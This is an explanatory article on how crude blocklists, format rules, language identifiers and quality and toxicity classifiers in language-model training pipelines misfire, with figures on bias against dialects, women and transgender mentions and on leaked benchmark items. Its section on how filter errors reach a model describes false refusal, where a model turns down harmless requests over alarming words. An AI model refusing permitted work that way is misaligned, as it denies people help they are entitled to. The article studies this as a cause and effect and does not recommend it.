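# How crude filters and classifiers in training data pipelines shape what aligned language models learn

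## What filters decide in the making of a language model

In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison looked through 15,026 rows that a script had cut from a 70,000-row dataset for training the chatbot WizardLM. The script was meant to remove moralising answers, but it searched for strings such as "I'm sorry," so it also deleted a reply that only asked the user to supply a missing text.

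A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To make an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and decline some requests, which is called aligning it. Almost every step involves far more text than anyone could read, so developers use software to select it. A filter, in the broad sense, is any automatic rule that removes a text, changes how often it appears in training, or gives it a score or category that a later step uses.

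The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases. If a text contains one of them, the software removes the text or passes it on for closer checking. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that matches strings of characters. One short pattern can cover "kill", "killed" and "killing". It will match them both in a death threat and in a manual on stopping a frozen computer process, because it matches characters regardless of meaning. Other rules use counts from the document. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web dataset, gives as examples the number of repeated words and the share of lines that end in punctuation.

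A classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples to sort or score texts. Quality classifiers score how closely a text resembles examples that their makers chose as good, and harm classifiers score how toxic, dangerous or otherwise unwanted it is. Counts and scores both need a threshold, the value at which the software acts. A threshold set for one language often doesn't suit another. Chinese words, for example, have fewer characters on average than German words, so FineWeb2 had to set its thresholds separately for each language.

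### From web crawl to assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process of turning raw pages into finished assistants for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The data and code are public, along with a count of what each filtering rule removed.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist of web addresses removed 2.3 billion, and limits on symbols removed 56.5 billion. Limits on length removed 103.4 billion, far more than any other rule. Further rules checked for repetition inside a document, boilerplate such as "items in cart", languages other than English, and suspicious sentences. About 15% of the documents, or 38.7 billion, remained.

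The team then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. This choice also affects what the model learns, because pages that many sites copy tend to be slightly better than average, and deduplication discards that signal. To restore some repetition selectively, the researchers ran two classifiers over the remaining pages, one to sort them into 24 topics and one to score their quality. Within each topic, they dropped the bottom 40% of pages by score and let the top 5% appear up to seven times. They had already used experiments with small trial models to set each topic's share of the mix.

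Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-value data. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, compared with nearly six trillion before it. The only ordinary web pages included came from a high-quality subset. New filters removed worked solutions written by other models if they broke off, repeated themselves heavily or contained more than 5% Chinese characters. Some developers tighten a single threshold as training goes on. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), that model's developers ranked documents by a score for educational value and, in the later phases of training, kept the top 50% and then the top 35%.

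Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate instruction data, which are pairs of requests and answers. Safety data, used here and in later steps, teach it which requests to refuse and how. Most of the Olmo filters at this stage removed around 1% of a dataset or less, but one step removed 48% of a batch of 74,997 real conversations from the WildChat collection. For chat data like this, the step relies on tags in the dataset that mark a prompt or a response as unsafe.

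The next stage is preference training, in which the model sees two answers to a request and learns to favour one. The Olmo team filtered only the preferred answers, reasoning that a bad rejected answer could still provide a useful contrast. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scorer may be a fixed program or a model that grades answers, called a reward model. For Olmo 3, the scorer depended on the kind of prompt. A program compared maths answers with a reference and gave 1 or 0, while another language model graded open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1.

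Commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens and says that screening for illegal content "may include" keyword-based rules, matching against digital fingerprints of known files, and classifiers. It gives no thresholds or error rates. Anthropic names "deduplication and classification" among its methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists safety filtering and quality filtering. Outsiders therefore measure filters' mistakes mostly in open projects.

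### Why the rules are crude

The Olmo team's first pass over the crawl cost about $11,300 in rented computing, or roughly four and a half cents per million documents. Having a capable language model read every page instead, at a tenth of a cent each, would have cost about $250 million. The computing that trained the largest Olmo 3 model cost about $2.75 million at market rates.

The need to save computation also determines the order of the rules. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for phones, describes a sequence that discards as much as possible early on so that later steps have less to process. It reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion. This order is sensible, but it means that the crudest rules, which need the least computation, run first, and a better classifier later in the sequence can't restore what they wrongly discard. The pipeline for *CuraWeb* (2026), another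 web dataset, avoids this problem for some documents. A model first assigns each document to a category, and documents in mathematics, science and code skip the simple rules.

The need to save computation also shapes the classifiers. An accurate topic classifier with 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) already existed, but it was too slow for billions of pages, so Ettinger and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler one built with fastText, a tool for fast text classification.

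Developers can use larger models as filters when a collection is smaller. The Olmo corpus also drew on about 156 million PDF files, and the team used a 12-billion-parameter language model to check the first page of each for private information. A second model classified each document by type. Document type matters because a conference paper and a bank statement may contain the same name and employer, but only the paper was meant for the public, and a regex for names could not distinguish between them.

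### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target class. Recall is the share of items in the target class that the filter flags. On a test sample of 20,000 pages, the fastText topic classifier had a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.575 for adult content. The pages it flagged usually were adult content, but it missed more than four in ten of the adult pages. Changing the threshold generally improves one measure and worsens the other.

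Precision depends on something outside the filter as well, namely the base rate, the share of all items that belong to the target class to begin with. Take 1,000,000 documents of which 0.1% are harmful, and a filter that has a recall of 95% and also flags 2% of harmless documents. Of the 1,000 harmful documents it catches 950. Of the 999,000 harmless ones it flags 19,980. So

precision = 950 / (950 + 19,980) ≈ 4.5%

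and more than 95 of every 100 flagged documents are harmless. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *a*, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *a*(1 − *b*)). On a test set that is half harmful, the very same filter would score 98%, which is why a precision figure from a balanced test set is close to useless for predicting what will happen on the web. To reach even 50% at the true base rate, the filter's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.1%.

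Low precision can be tolerable if a slower and better model rechecks the flagged documents, since it has to read only about 21,000 of them instead of a million. If nobody rechecks them, the effect depends largely on which harmless documents were flagged. If the 19,980 harmless documents are spread evenly across subjects, the loss is 2% of the harmless text, which would be hard to notice. If they all came from one subject that makes up 3% of the corpus (sexual health, say), that subject would lose two thirds of its pages.

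Recall can mislead too. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained small models on chess games and filtered out games in which a player gives check. The filter discards each such game with probability γ, its recall, and draws a replacement from the stream. The density of in-check positions that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

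f(γ) = (1 − γ) / [0.058 + 0.942(1 − γ)]

where 0.942 is the share of games that contain a check. With a recall of 95% the formula leaves 48% of the original density. The filter has thrown away most of the stream, and the few games that it missed make up nearly half of what is left. In the example with the million documents, where the target is rare, a recall of 95% leaves only about 5% of the original density.

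### How a filter's error reaches the model

There are four routes.

- The filter deletes a text. A page about breast cancer contains a word on the blocklist, and the model never sees it.
- The filter changes a text's weight. An empty page that happens to resemble the quality classifier's good examples lands in the top 5%, and the model reads it seven times.
- The filter attaches a wrong label. A harm classifier marks a correct answer about medicine doses as dangerous, and preference training then teaches the model to avoid such answers.
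- The filter misroutes an example, sending it to the wrong category and so to the wrong answer, rule or reward. A question about killing a computer process goes to the category for violence, and the model trains on a refusal.

Deletion and weighting change what the model reads. A single mistake usually does little damage, since other pages may well cover the same material. Mislabeled or misrouted text stays in the training data, but the model learns something false from it, so fewer of these mistakes are probably enough to do harm. The likely symptom is false refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word.

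A single classifier can affect a model through several of these routes. The Olmo topic classifier had a recall of 0.574 for history and geography, and since each topic has its own quota in the mix, a history page classified under another topic gets that topic's weight. Deliberate weighting does seem to affect the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight decline on general-knowledge tests to their emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Misrouting could also affect reinforcement learning. If a maths problem ended up among the open-ended chat prompts, a language model's score would replace the comparison with the correct result. This is an inference from how the system works, and nobody has counted such errors.

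### Errors in the data and changes in the model

Showing that a filter makes mistakes is much easier than showing that the mistakes matter. For *CuraWeb*, the researchers had a model annotate samples and people verify the annotations, then calculated each rule's precision. They dropped five rules that had low precision or a high risk of removing specialist text, and loosened others. These checks provide evidence about the data, but testing the effect on the model requires an ablation, which means training otherwise identical models with and without one component.

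Pages that look like junk to a human reader can still be useful for training a large model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same text. One filter required only that a document contain at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of", and it kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest pipeline kept 2.1%. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough passes over the data, did best with no filter.

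Filters are still useful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full crawl might overtake training on a filtered one at around 10³⁰ computing operations, an enormous budget, and the usual rules still help at small scale. In *FLUX* (2026), a comparison of data pipelines, models with 530 million parameters averaged 41.76 on a set of benchmarks when their data was filtered only by web address and language. They averaged 44.31 with the fuller set of rules from FineWeb, a widely used web dataset, even though those rules left 24.5 billion tokens instead of 42.4 billion. Both experiments measure general ability and don't directly test whether an assistant will refuse a harmless question.

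Measuring a filter's effect on one particular skill takes a more elaborate experiment. Besides its chess models, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* trained models on web text from which a small classifier had removed material on astronomy, the programming language Rust, and Chinese. The classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each document. The researchers set its thresholds so that a known share of each subject remained, then tested the models on words that only someone with the skill would predict. Adjusting the threshold could not get the share of astronomy below a tenth, so for lower levels they had to remove documents by their reference labels. The main experiment took 48 training runs for three subjects, which partly explains why, for so many filters, researchers have audited only the data.

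## Keyword lists and format rules for raw web text

Many of the rules that developers run on raw web pages come from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which researchers at Google built in 2019 to train a model called T5. They wanted English text and started from one month of Common Crawl, which was mostly menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists the rules they wrote to clean it up. Other developers then borrowed the rules, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists several of them under mC4 and MADLAD-400, two multilingual corpora.

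### The format rules and what else they hit

C4's script kept a line of text only if it ended in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. Sentences usually end that way and menu items don't, so the rule is a simple way to detect prose, but it also removes headlines, list items, table rows and many lines of verse. Because the script removes individual lines, a recipe can lose its ingredients but keep its method. Text written without any of these marks is lost entirely. The rule also assumes English punctuation, so it couldn't be used for mC4, the multilingual version of C4.

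Two length rules removed lines with fewer than three words and pages with fewer than five sentences. They got rid of button labels and nearly empty pages, but also short lines of dialogue ("Who's there?"), dictionary entries and brief answers to questions, all of which can be good English.

The curly-bracket rule deleted every page that contained the character "{". The team wanted only prose, and that bracket appears in many programming languages but hardly ever in ordinary prose. Because a single bracket is enough, the rule also deletes a long tutorial with three lines of code, a page of mathematics written in the LaTeX typesetting language, and a news article that contains a stray piece of the site's template. This was a reasonable trade for T5, which the researchers tested on tasks such as translation and summarising, but it makes less sense for an assistant that is supposed to write programs.

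Some smaller rules removed particular kinds of junk. The script cut every line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages warn visitors to switch it on. It also deleted pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once.

The share of pages that rules like these remove depends a good deal on what the pages are for. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, which they used to work out who had made each site. They then applied 19 rules from Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, to one random page from each site. The rules set limits on length, repetition, symbols and the frequency of common English words. They removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Among individuals' sites, they removed 42% of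 jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. The researchers read pages from some of the heavily filtered topics and found lists of product names and specifications whose original content may have been mostly pictures.

### One bad word removes the page

C4's script also deleted any page containing a word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes slurs but also "sex" and "porn". The list was first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false match removes one suggestion rather than a whole page. C4 had no second check, whereas some later pipelines send matching pages to a classifier instead of deleting them outright.

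Deleting a page for a single match is especially hard on long documents. Suppose each word has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being on the list. A page of *n* words then survives with probability

(1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

which gives a 400-word page about an 8% chance of deletion and a 10,000-word report about an 86% chance. Words in real text aren't independent of each other, but the corpus sizes fit this pattern. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 both with and without the word list. Without it, the corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. With it, 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens remain. The list therefore removed less than 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The average deleted document had about 1,400 tokens, and the average survivor had about 430.

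Dodge and colleagues also took a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents and used an algorithm to cluster them by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, which held 31% of the sample, were largely sexual, so most of the deleted text doesn't seem to have been pornographic. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The 31% is only a rough estimate of how much was pornography, because the researchers judged clusters and not single documents. The list's precision could be higher, since the C4 team wanted to remove offensive language in general and some of the other 69% may have been hateful.

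To see which groups of people the deletions affected, the researchers searched for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion with 22 regular expressions. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest association with deletion. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, but the list also deleted a lot of harmless text about sexual orientation.

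The audit found a much larger gap between dialects. The researchers used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, to assign each document to a variety of English. The word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model may misclassify web pages because it was trained on tweets, and if it treats swearing as a sign of a dialect, part of the gap is circular, since the word list also targets swearing. The word list also doesn't explain most of the scarcity of African American English, which made up 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus. Restoring the deleted documents would have raised that only to about 0.11%. The rest of the scarcity must come from what people put on the web, what Common Crawl collected, the other rules, or the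 dialect model's errors.

### Word lists and classifiers since C4

It is hard to find out how many current models depend on a list like this. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining. Developers:

- took text only from established sources such as Wikipedia
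- followed links that Reddit users had upvoted
- ran quality classifiers
- ran toxicity classifiers
- applied word lists or other fixed rules
- blocked web addresses
- involved human reviewers
- referred to a safety policy of their own

The resulting table lists ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, under "not mentioned". Developers also disclose less than they used to. Early reports often came with code and data, while the report on Google's Gemma mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

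Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters themselves. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from the August 2024 crawl and searched them for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. They counted how many of these mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

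| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
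| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Every word list and toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women than of men from the same background, except for a tie under Perspective. Part of this gap reflects real pornography, since the most affected occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Some of the removals of men were probably mistakes. All the sentences named somebody, and one of the five most common matches for the C4 list was "dick", which is also a first name. The five most common matches for the slur list included "married to".

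The choice of filter also determines which kinds of harmful text are removed. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. The two similarity filters removed more mentions of men than of women, but they are poor at removing toxic text. The Wikipedia one kept more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger audit. It covers four pretraining filters: the C4 word list, the slur list, the fastText classifier that the makers of the Dolma corpus used, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also covers three guardrails, models that screen requests and answers once an assistant is in use. The researchers took 72,659 sentences from Common Crawl that at least one filter had flagged, and 257,210 unflagged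 sentences from the same documents.

The C4 list flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones. It also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. All three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The slur list flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often, because it has hardly any words that refer to transgender people.

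According to the paper, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are not the share of mentions that a corpus would lose. (In the earlier benchmark, on documents from the same crawl, the C4 list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions.) Selecting sentences this way can even reverse a comparison between groups. For example, groups A and B might have 1,000 sentences each. If the filters flagged 10 sentences about A, 8 of them because of the word list, and 100 about B, 50 of them because of the word list, the audit would report 80% for A and 50% for B, even though the list removed more sentences about B.

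The stated basis doesn't quite fit the numbers either. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so the calculation must have included some unflagged sentences. A flag rate also can't distinguish a pornographic advertisement that uses the word "transgender" from a clinic's page that does. The audit is decent evidence that sexual vocabulary and transgender mentions often occur together in web text, and that word lists and guardrails react to this in similar ways, but it doesn't show how much text about transgender people a corpus loses.

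The paper doesn't explain its unusual figures for Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of mentions of the region and two of the guardrails flagged more than 95%, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. A rate of 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences, so the pattern isn't due to chance in a tiny sample. One possible cause is a batch of near-identical adult pages that name a Central American country, since these would contain many sexual words and almost no slurs. If so, the high rates reflect spam in the crawl and are little evidence of how filters treat the region.

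Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. They would have kept, for example, a sentence about scraping a wart to examine the blood clots inside, which the fastText classifier had marked as toxic. The annotators agreed with each other in 85% of cases, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. But Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so clear cases are underrepresented, and the share of mistakes among all flagged sentences on the web is probably lower than 88.5%.

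### Language identification

Nearly every pipeline also sorts pages by language. A language identifier is a small classifier that uses short strings of characters or words to assign a probability to each language it covers. The C4 team kept a page only if the tool langdetect gave English a probability of at least 99%. Lucy and colleagues list lower thresholds of 50% for Meta's LLaMA and 65% for the RefinedWeb corpus.

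Language identifiers usually give a whole page one label, which works badly for pages in more than one language. Lucy and colleagues found that this can remove English text from regions where English isn't the main language. Language identifiers also do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties of English.

Closely related languages are even harder to identify. *What Language is This?* (2026) gives the example of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, which share most of their spelling and many word parts. The paper's new method distinguishes such varieties much better, raising a standard accuracy score from 0.53 to 0.72, but it still makes many errors. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) adds that the mainstream tests of language identifiers aren't good enough to judge how well a tool separates similar languages. A wrong label usually means deletion in an English-only corpus, but in a multilingual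 one it may put a Serbian page among the Croatian pages, where the page has to pass thresholds that developers set for Croatian.

Low base rates also make language identification less precise for small languages. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a given language, and an identifier correctly labels 95% of those pages but wrongly gives the same label to 0.1% of all other pages. Only about 1% of the pages with that label are really in the language. Raising the threshold would make the collection cleaner but lose more of the few real pages.

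Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *CommonLID* that most of the available training text for many small languages is religious, so a language identifier may recognise a Bible translation but miss a forum post. They recruited more than eighty annotators to label lines of web text in 109 language varieties, and tested eight popular identifiers. None did well on every kind of text, and older tests overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. When the team used an English detector to remove stray English lines from its own data, it had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Shona and Southern Sotho because the detector mistook too many lines in those languages for English. This happened even with Shona, which, unlike Pidgin, doesn't share much of its vocabulary with English.

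The new test probably understates the problem because the researchers used existing identifiers to find candidate pages, so annotators could not see text that every identifier had missed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues expect better identification to lead to better models for these languages. This is plausible, but they tested only the identifiers.

### What the rules do for a trained model

Despite these errors, simple rules often improve models. The C4 team trained one model with about 220 million parameters on its corpus and another on a version with only the language filter. The second model did worse on every task, scoring 68.04 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 71.36 for the C4 model. The experiment tested all the other rules and the removal of duplicates together, so it doesn't show how much any one of them helped. It also favoured filtering, because each model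 trained on only about 34 billion tokens, a fraction of C4, and so had enough text even after pages were removed.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested C4's format rules individually and in combination. They applied some basic filters to the crawl that C4 came from, then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens for each version of the data. They compared the rules on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The end-punctuation rule brought the largest single gain but removed around 30% of the tokens. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% and a rule on word length 4.3%, and each helped a little. All the rules except end punctuation together removed about 7% and did better than end punctuation alone. The researchers therefore adopted all the others and left out the end-punctuation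 rule because it removed too much text.

They then looked for gentler replacements. They computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of an old crawl, picked 16 thresholds at which the two differed, and trained models to test each one. Three survived:

- drop a page if 12% or less of its lines end in punctuation (10.14% of tokens)
- drop it if repeated lines make up at least a tenth of its characters (12.47%)
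- drop it if at least two thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73%)

Together, the filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The first is a milder form of C4's punctuation rule that applies to the page as a whole and removes a third as many tokens.

This is good evidence that format rules help small models on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but it doesn't show that the rules are harmless. For instance, none of the eight tests involved programming, so the experiments could not have detected any harm to coding ability from the curly-bracket rule, which FineWeb still applies.

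More recent experiments suggest that the benefit depends on scale. Besides full pipelines, Mohri and colleagues tested three simple rules separately. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the tokens in their sample, a filter against repetition kept 45.3%, and the third checked for common English words. The smallest model did better with any of the three than with unfiltered text. Large models with enough training did better on unfiltered text, even though most of it wasn't in English and the researchers measured success on English text. The repetition rule was not the best or second-best choice at any level of compute. Models with 330 million parameters also gained from extra pages with their words shuffled, except at the largest dose, where the model had not yet caught up when training stopped. But for the whole crawl, the estimated point at which unfiltered text becomes better is about 2,000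 times the largest training run the paper cites, so the rules are still worth using for now.

None of these experiments tests the C4 word list on its own. Penedo and colleagues don't report a result for it, and the C4 team's comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the other filters. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on such data "will perform poorly" on text from and about minorities, but they inferred this from the deletions.

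*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* comes closest to measuring the data's effect on a model when it examines text that the filters kept. The researchers asked a question-answering model based on T5 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups. The model tended to link "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers say they haven't shown a causal link. C4 is public both with and without the word list applied, so a direct test of the list would be fairly simple. Researchers could train the same model on each version and compare how well the two handle the kinds of text that the list removes.

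## Scoring web pages and instruction examples for quality

Format rules can remove broken pages, but they can't rank the billions of pages that pass. To rank them, developers train quality classifiers, mostly by much the same method. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that this method improves models, but not by finding pages that resemble the good texts it starts from.

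### How a quality classifier is built

Developers first choose a set of texts to count as good. For Meta's LLaMA this was Wikipedia, and for Google's PaLM it was Wikipedia and books. More recent choices resemble an assistant's answers. For DCLM, an open web dataset with a widely used classifier, the set consisted of instructions with machine-written answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The Olmo 3 team used both sources, plus two collections of chatbot conversations.

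The developers then use a sample of ordinary web text as negative examples. Nobody has checked that these pages are bad, and some are surely excellent.

Next, software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its content. Nait Saada and colleagues used 384 numbers per text and drew the same number of texts from each of the two sets. They used these embeddings to train a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the text probably came from the good set. The developers then score the whole pool and keep the top fraction, such as the best 10%.

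If the classifier were perfect, its score for a text *x* would be

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a text in the good set and in the web sample. Suppose that one kind of text makes up 1% of both sets. It scores 0.5. A kind that makes up 1% of the good set but only 0.01% of the web scores 0.99. With those two figures swapped, the score is 0.01, however well people write that kind of text. Accuracy and clarity don't appear in the formula at all. They affect the score only as far as the two sets happen to differ in them.

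The formula also implies that high-scoring pages needn't resemble the good set as a whole, because being unlike the web raises a page's score as much as being like the good texts does. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus and measured how well each model predicted the good texts. For two of the good sets, OpenOrca (instructions with answers from GPT models) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy text from public corpora), models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good texts less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

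To find out why, the researchers sorted KnowledgePile into tenths by the classifier's score. As filtering got stricter, predictions steadily improved for the top tenth and got much worse for the bottom tenth. The classifier had in effect filtered the good set too, selecting web pages similar to the part of it least like the web. That part is also closest to the school science questions in ARC-Easy, the test the researchers used most. This would explain how test results can improve while predictions of the good set as a whole get worse.

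Some developers train a quality classifier on ratings instead of a set of good examples. A large language model rates a sample of pages, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the ratings with less compute. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, learned from ratings of how useful a page would be for teaching. For its French and English models, *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. The prompt's criteria were accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience.

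This approach removes the arbitrary contrast set, but the small classifier adds its own errors. In a test on 10,000 documents, the Llama model gave the same label to 73% of those that the Gaperon classifier marked as high quality. It labeled most of the rest medium and only 3% low. The classifier also read only the first 512 tokens of each document, so a page with a good opening could score high even if it soon turned into advertising.

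### Short texts and exam questions

A classifier will use any difference that helps separate its two training sets, including differences its developers never considered. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained to separate them from a web sample gave short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also chose shorter texts for the web sample. The KnowledgePile classifier didn't have this bias, so the cause was the pairing of OpenOrca with the web sample, not the method in general.

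Length is about the easiest such bias to find because it is simple to measure. A classifier could just as well favor a cheerful tone, numbered steps or restating the question, which are harder to spot. Nait Saada and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on benchmark questions. The top-scoring pages were often not the ones most like the benchmark, which suggests that those classifiers had picked up irrelevant features too.

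Godey and colleagues found a bias with more awkward consequences. Many benchmarks are public, and websites copy their questions and answers. To see how classifiers treat such pages, the researchers hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked all 100,000 with four quality classifiers. Fifteen items came from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), ten from GSM8K (school maths problems) and ten from GPQA (hard science questions).

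The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only that top 5% discards 95% of the pool but none of the leaked benchmark items, which therefore become 20 times as common in the training data. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked benchmark items high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour them.

The likely reason is the choice of good texts. OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five both consist largely of a short question followed by a direct answer and a little reasoning, which is also the form of a solved exam question. The FineWeb-Edu prompt asked for material suited to teaching, and exam questions fit that as well. Since the Olmo 3 classifier learned from the same two sources as DCLM's, it probably shares the tendency, although Godey and colleagues didn't test it. With the repetition that the Olmo team applies,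 a leaked question in the top tier could appear in training up to seven times. (For midtraining, the team did develop a new procedure for removing benchmark questions.)

It is harder to say whether this has inflated anyone's results. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two earlier Olmo generations for the exact text of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the data for the first generation and 24% in the data for the second, whose developers had switched to the DCLM classifier. But the two corpora also differ in other ways, and some matches were meaningless, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in unrelated text.

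The Olmo 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. Models trained on other data had similar gaps, 6.2 points for an early Gaperon model and 6.4 for EuroLLM, a European model. Either the same leaked pages are in all the models' training data and were memorised, or the matched questions are simply easier. The experiment with the hidden items is good evidence that the DCLM classifier ranks such pages high, even though it used only 35 items, but the comparison of scores can't show how much the models gained from that ranking.

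### Quality filters and African American Language

The C4 word list removed a far larger share of documents in African American English than in White-aligned English. A quality classifier could have a similar effect without a word list if its examples of good text include little writing in the dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters for this effect on the dialect, which it calls African American Language (AAL). The filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models that rate text.

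The study tested 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered web corpus. A statistical dialect model had assigned 235,490 of the pages to African American Language (AAL) with a probability of at least 80%, and an equal number to White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers trained with Wikipedia among their examples of good text.

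The result is less reliable than it sounds because the dialect model makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAL read a sample of C4 pages that the same model had flagged. They found features of the dialect in only 31% of the pages to which the model gave an 80% to 90% probability of being in AAL, and in 23% of those above 90%. The model seems to flag pages because of abbreviations in search terms and names such as "Lil Wayne". If the RedPajama pages are similar, most of the pages in the AAL group weren't in AAL, and the filters may have given them low scores because they were lists of search terms. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter on average, which could have affected their scores if some of the filters respond to length.

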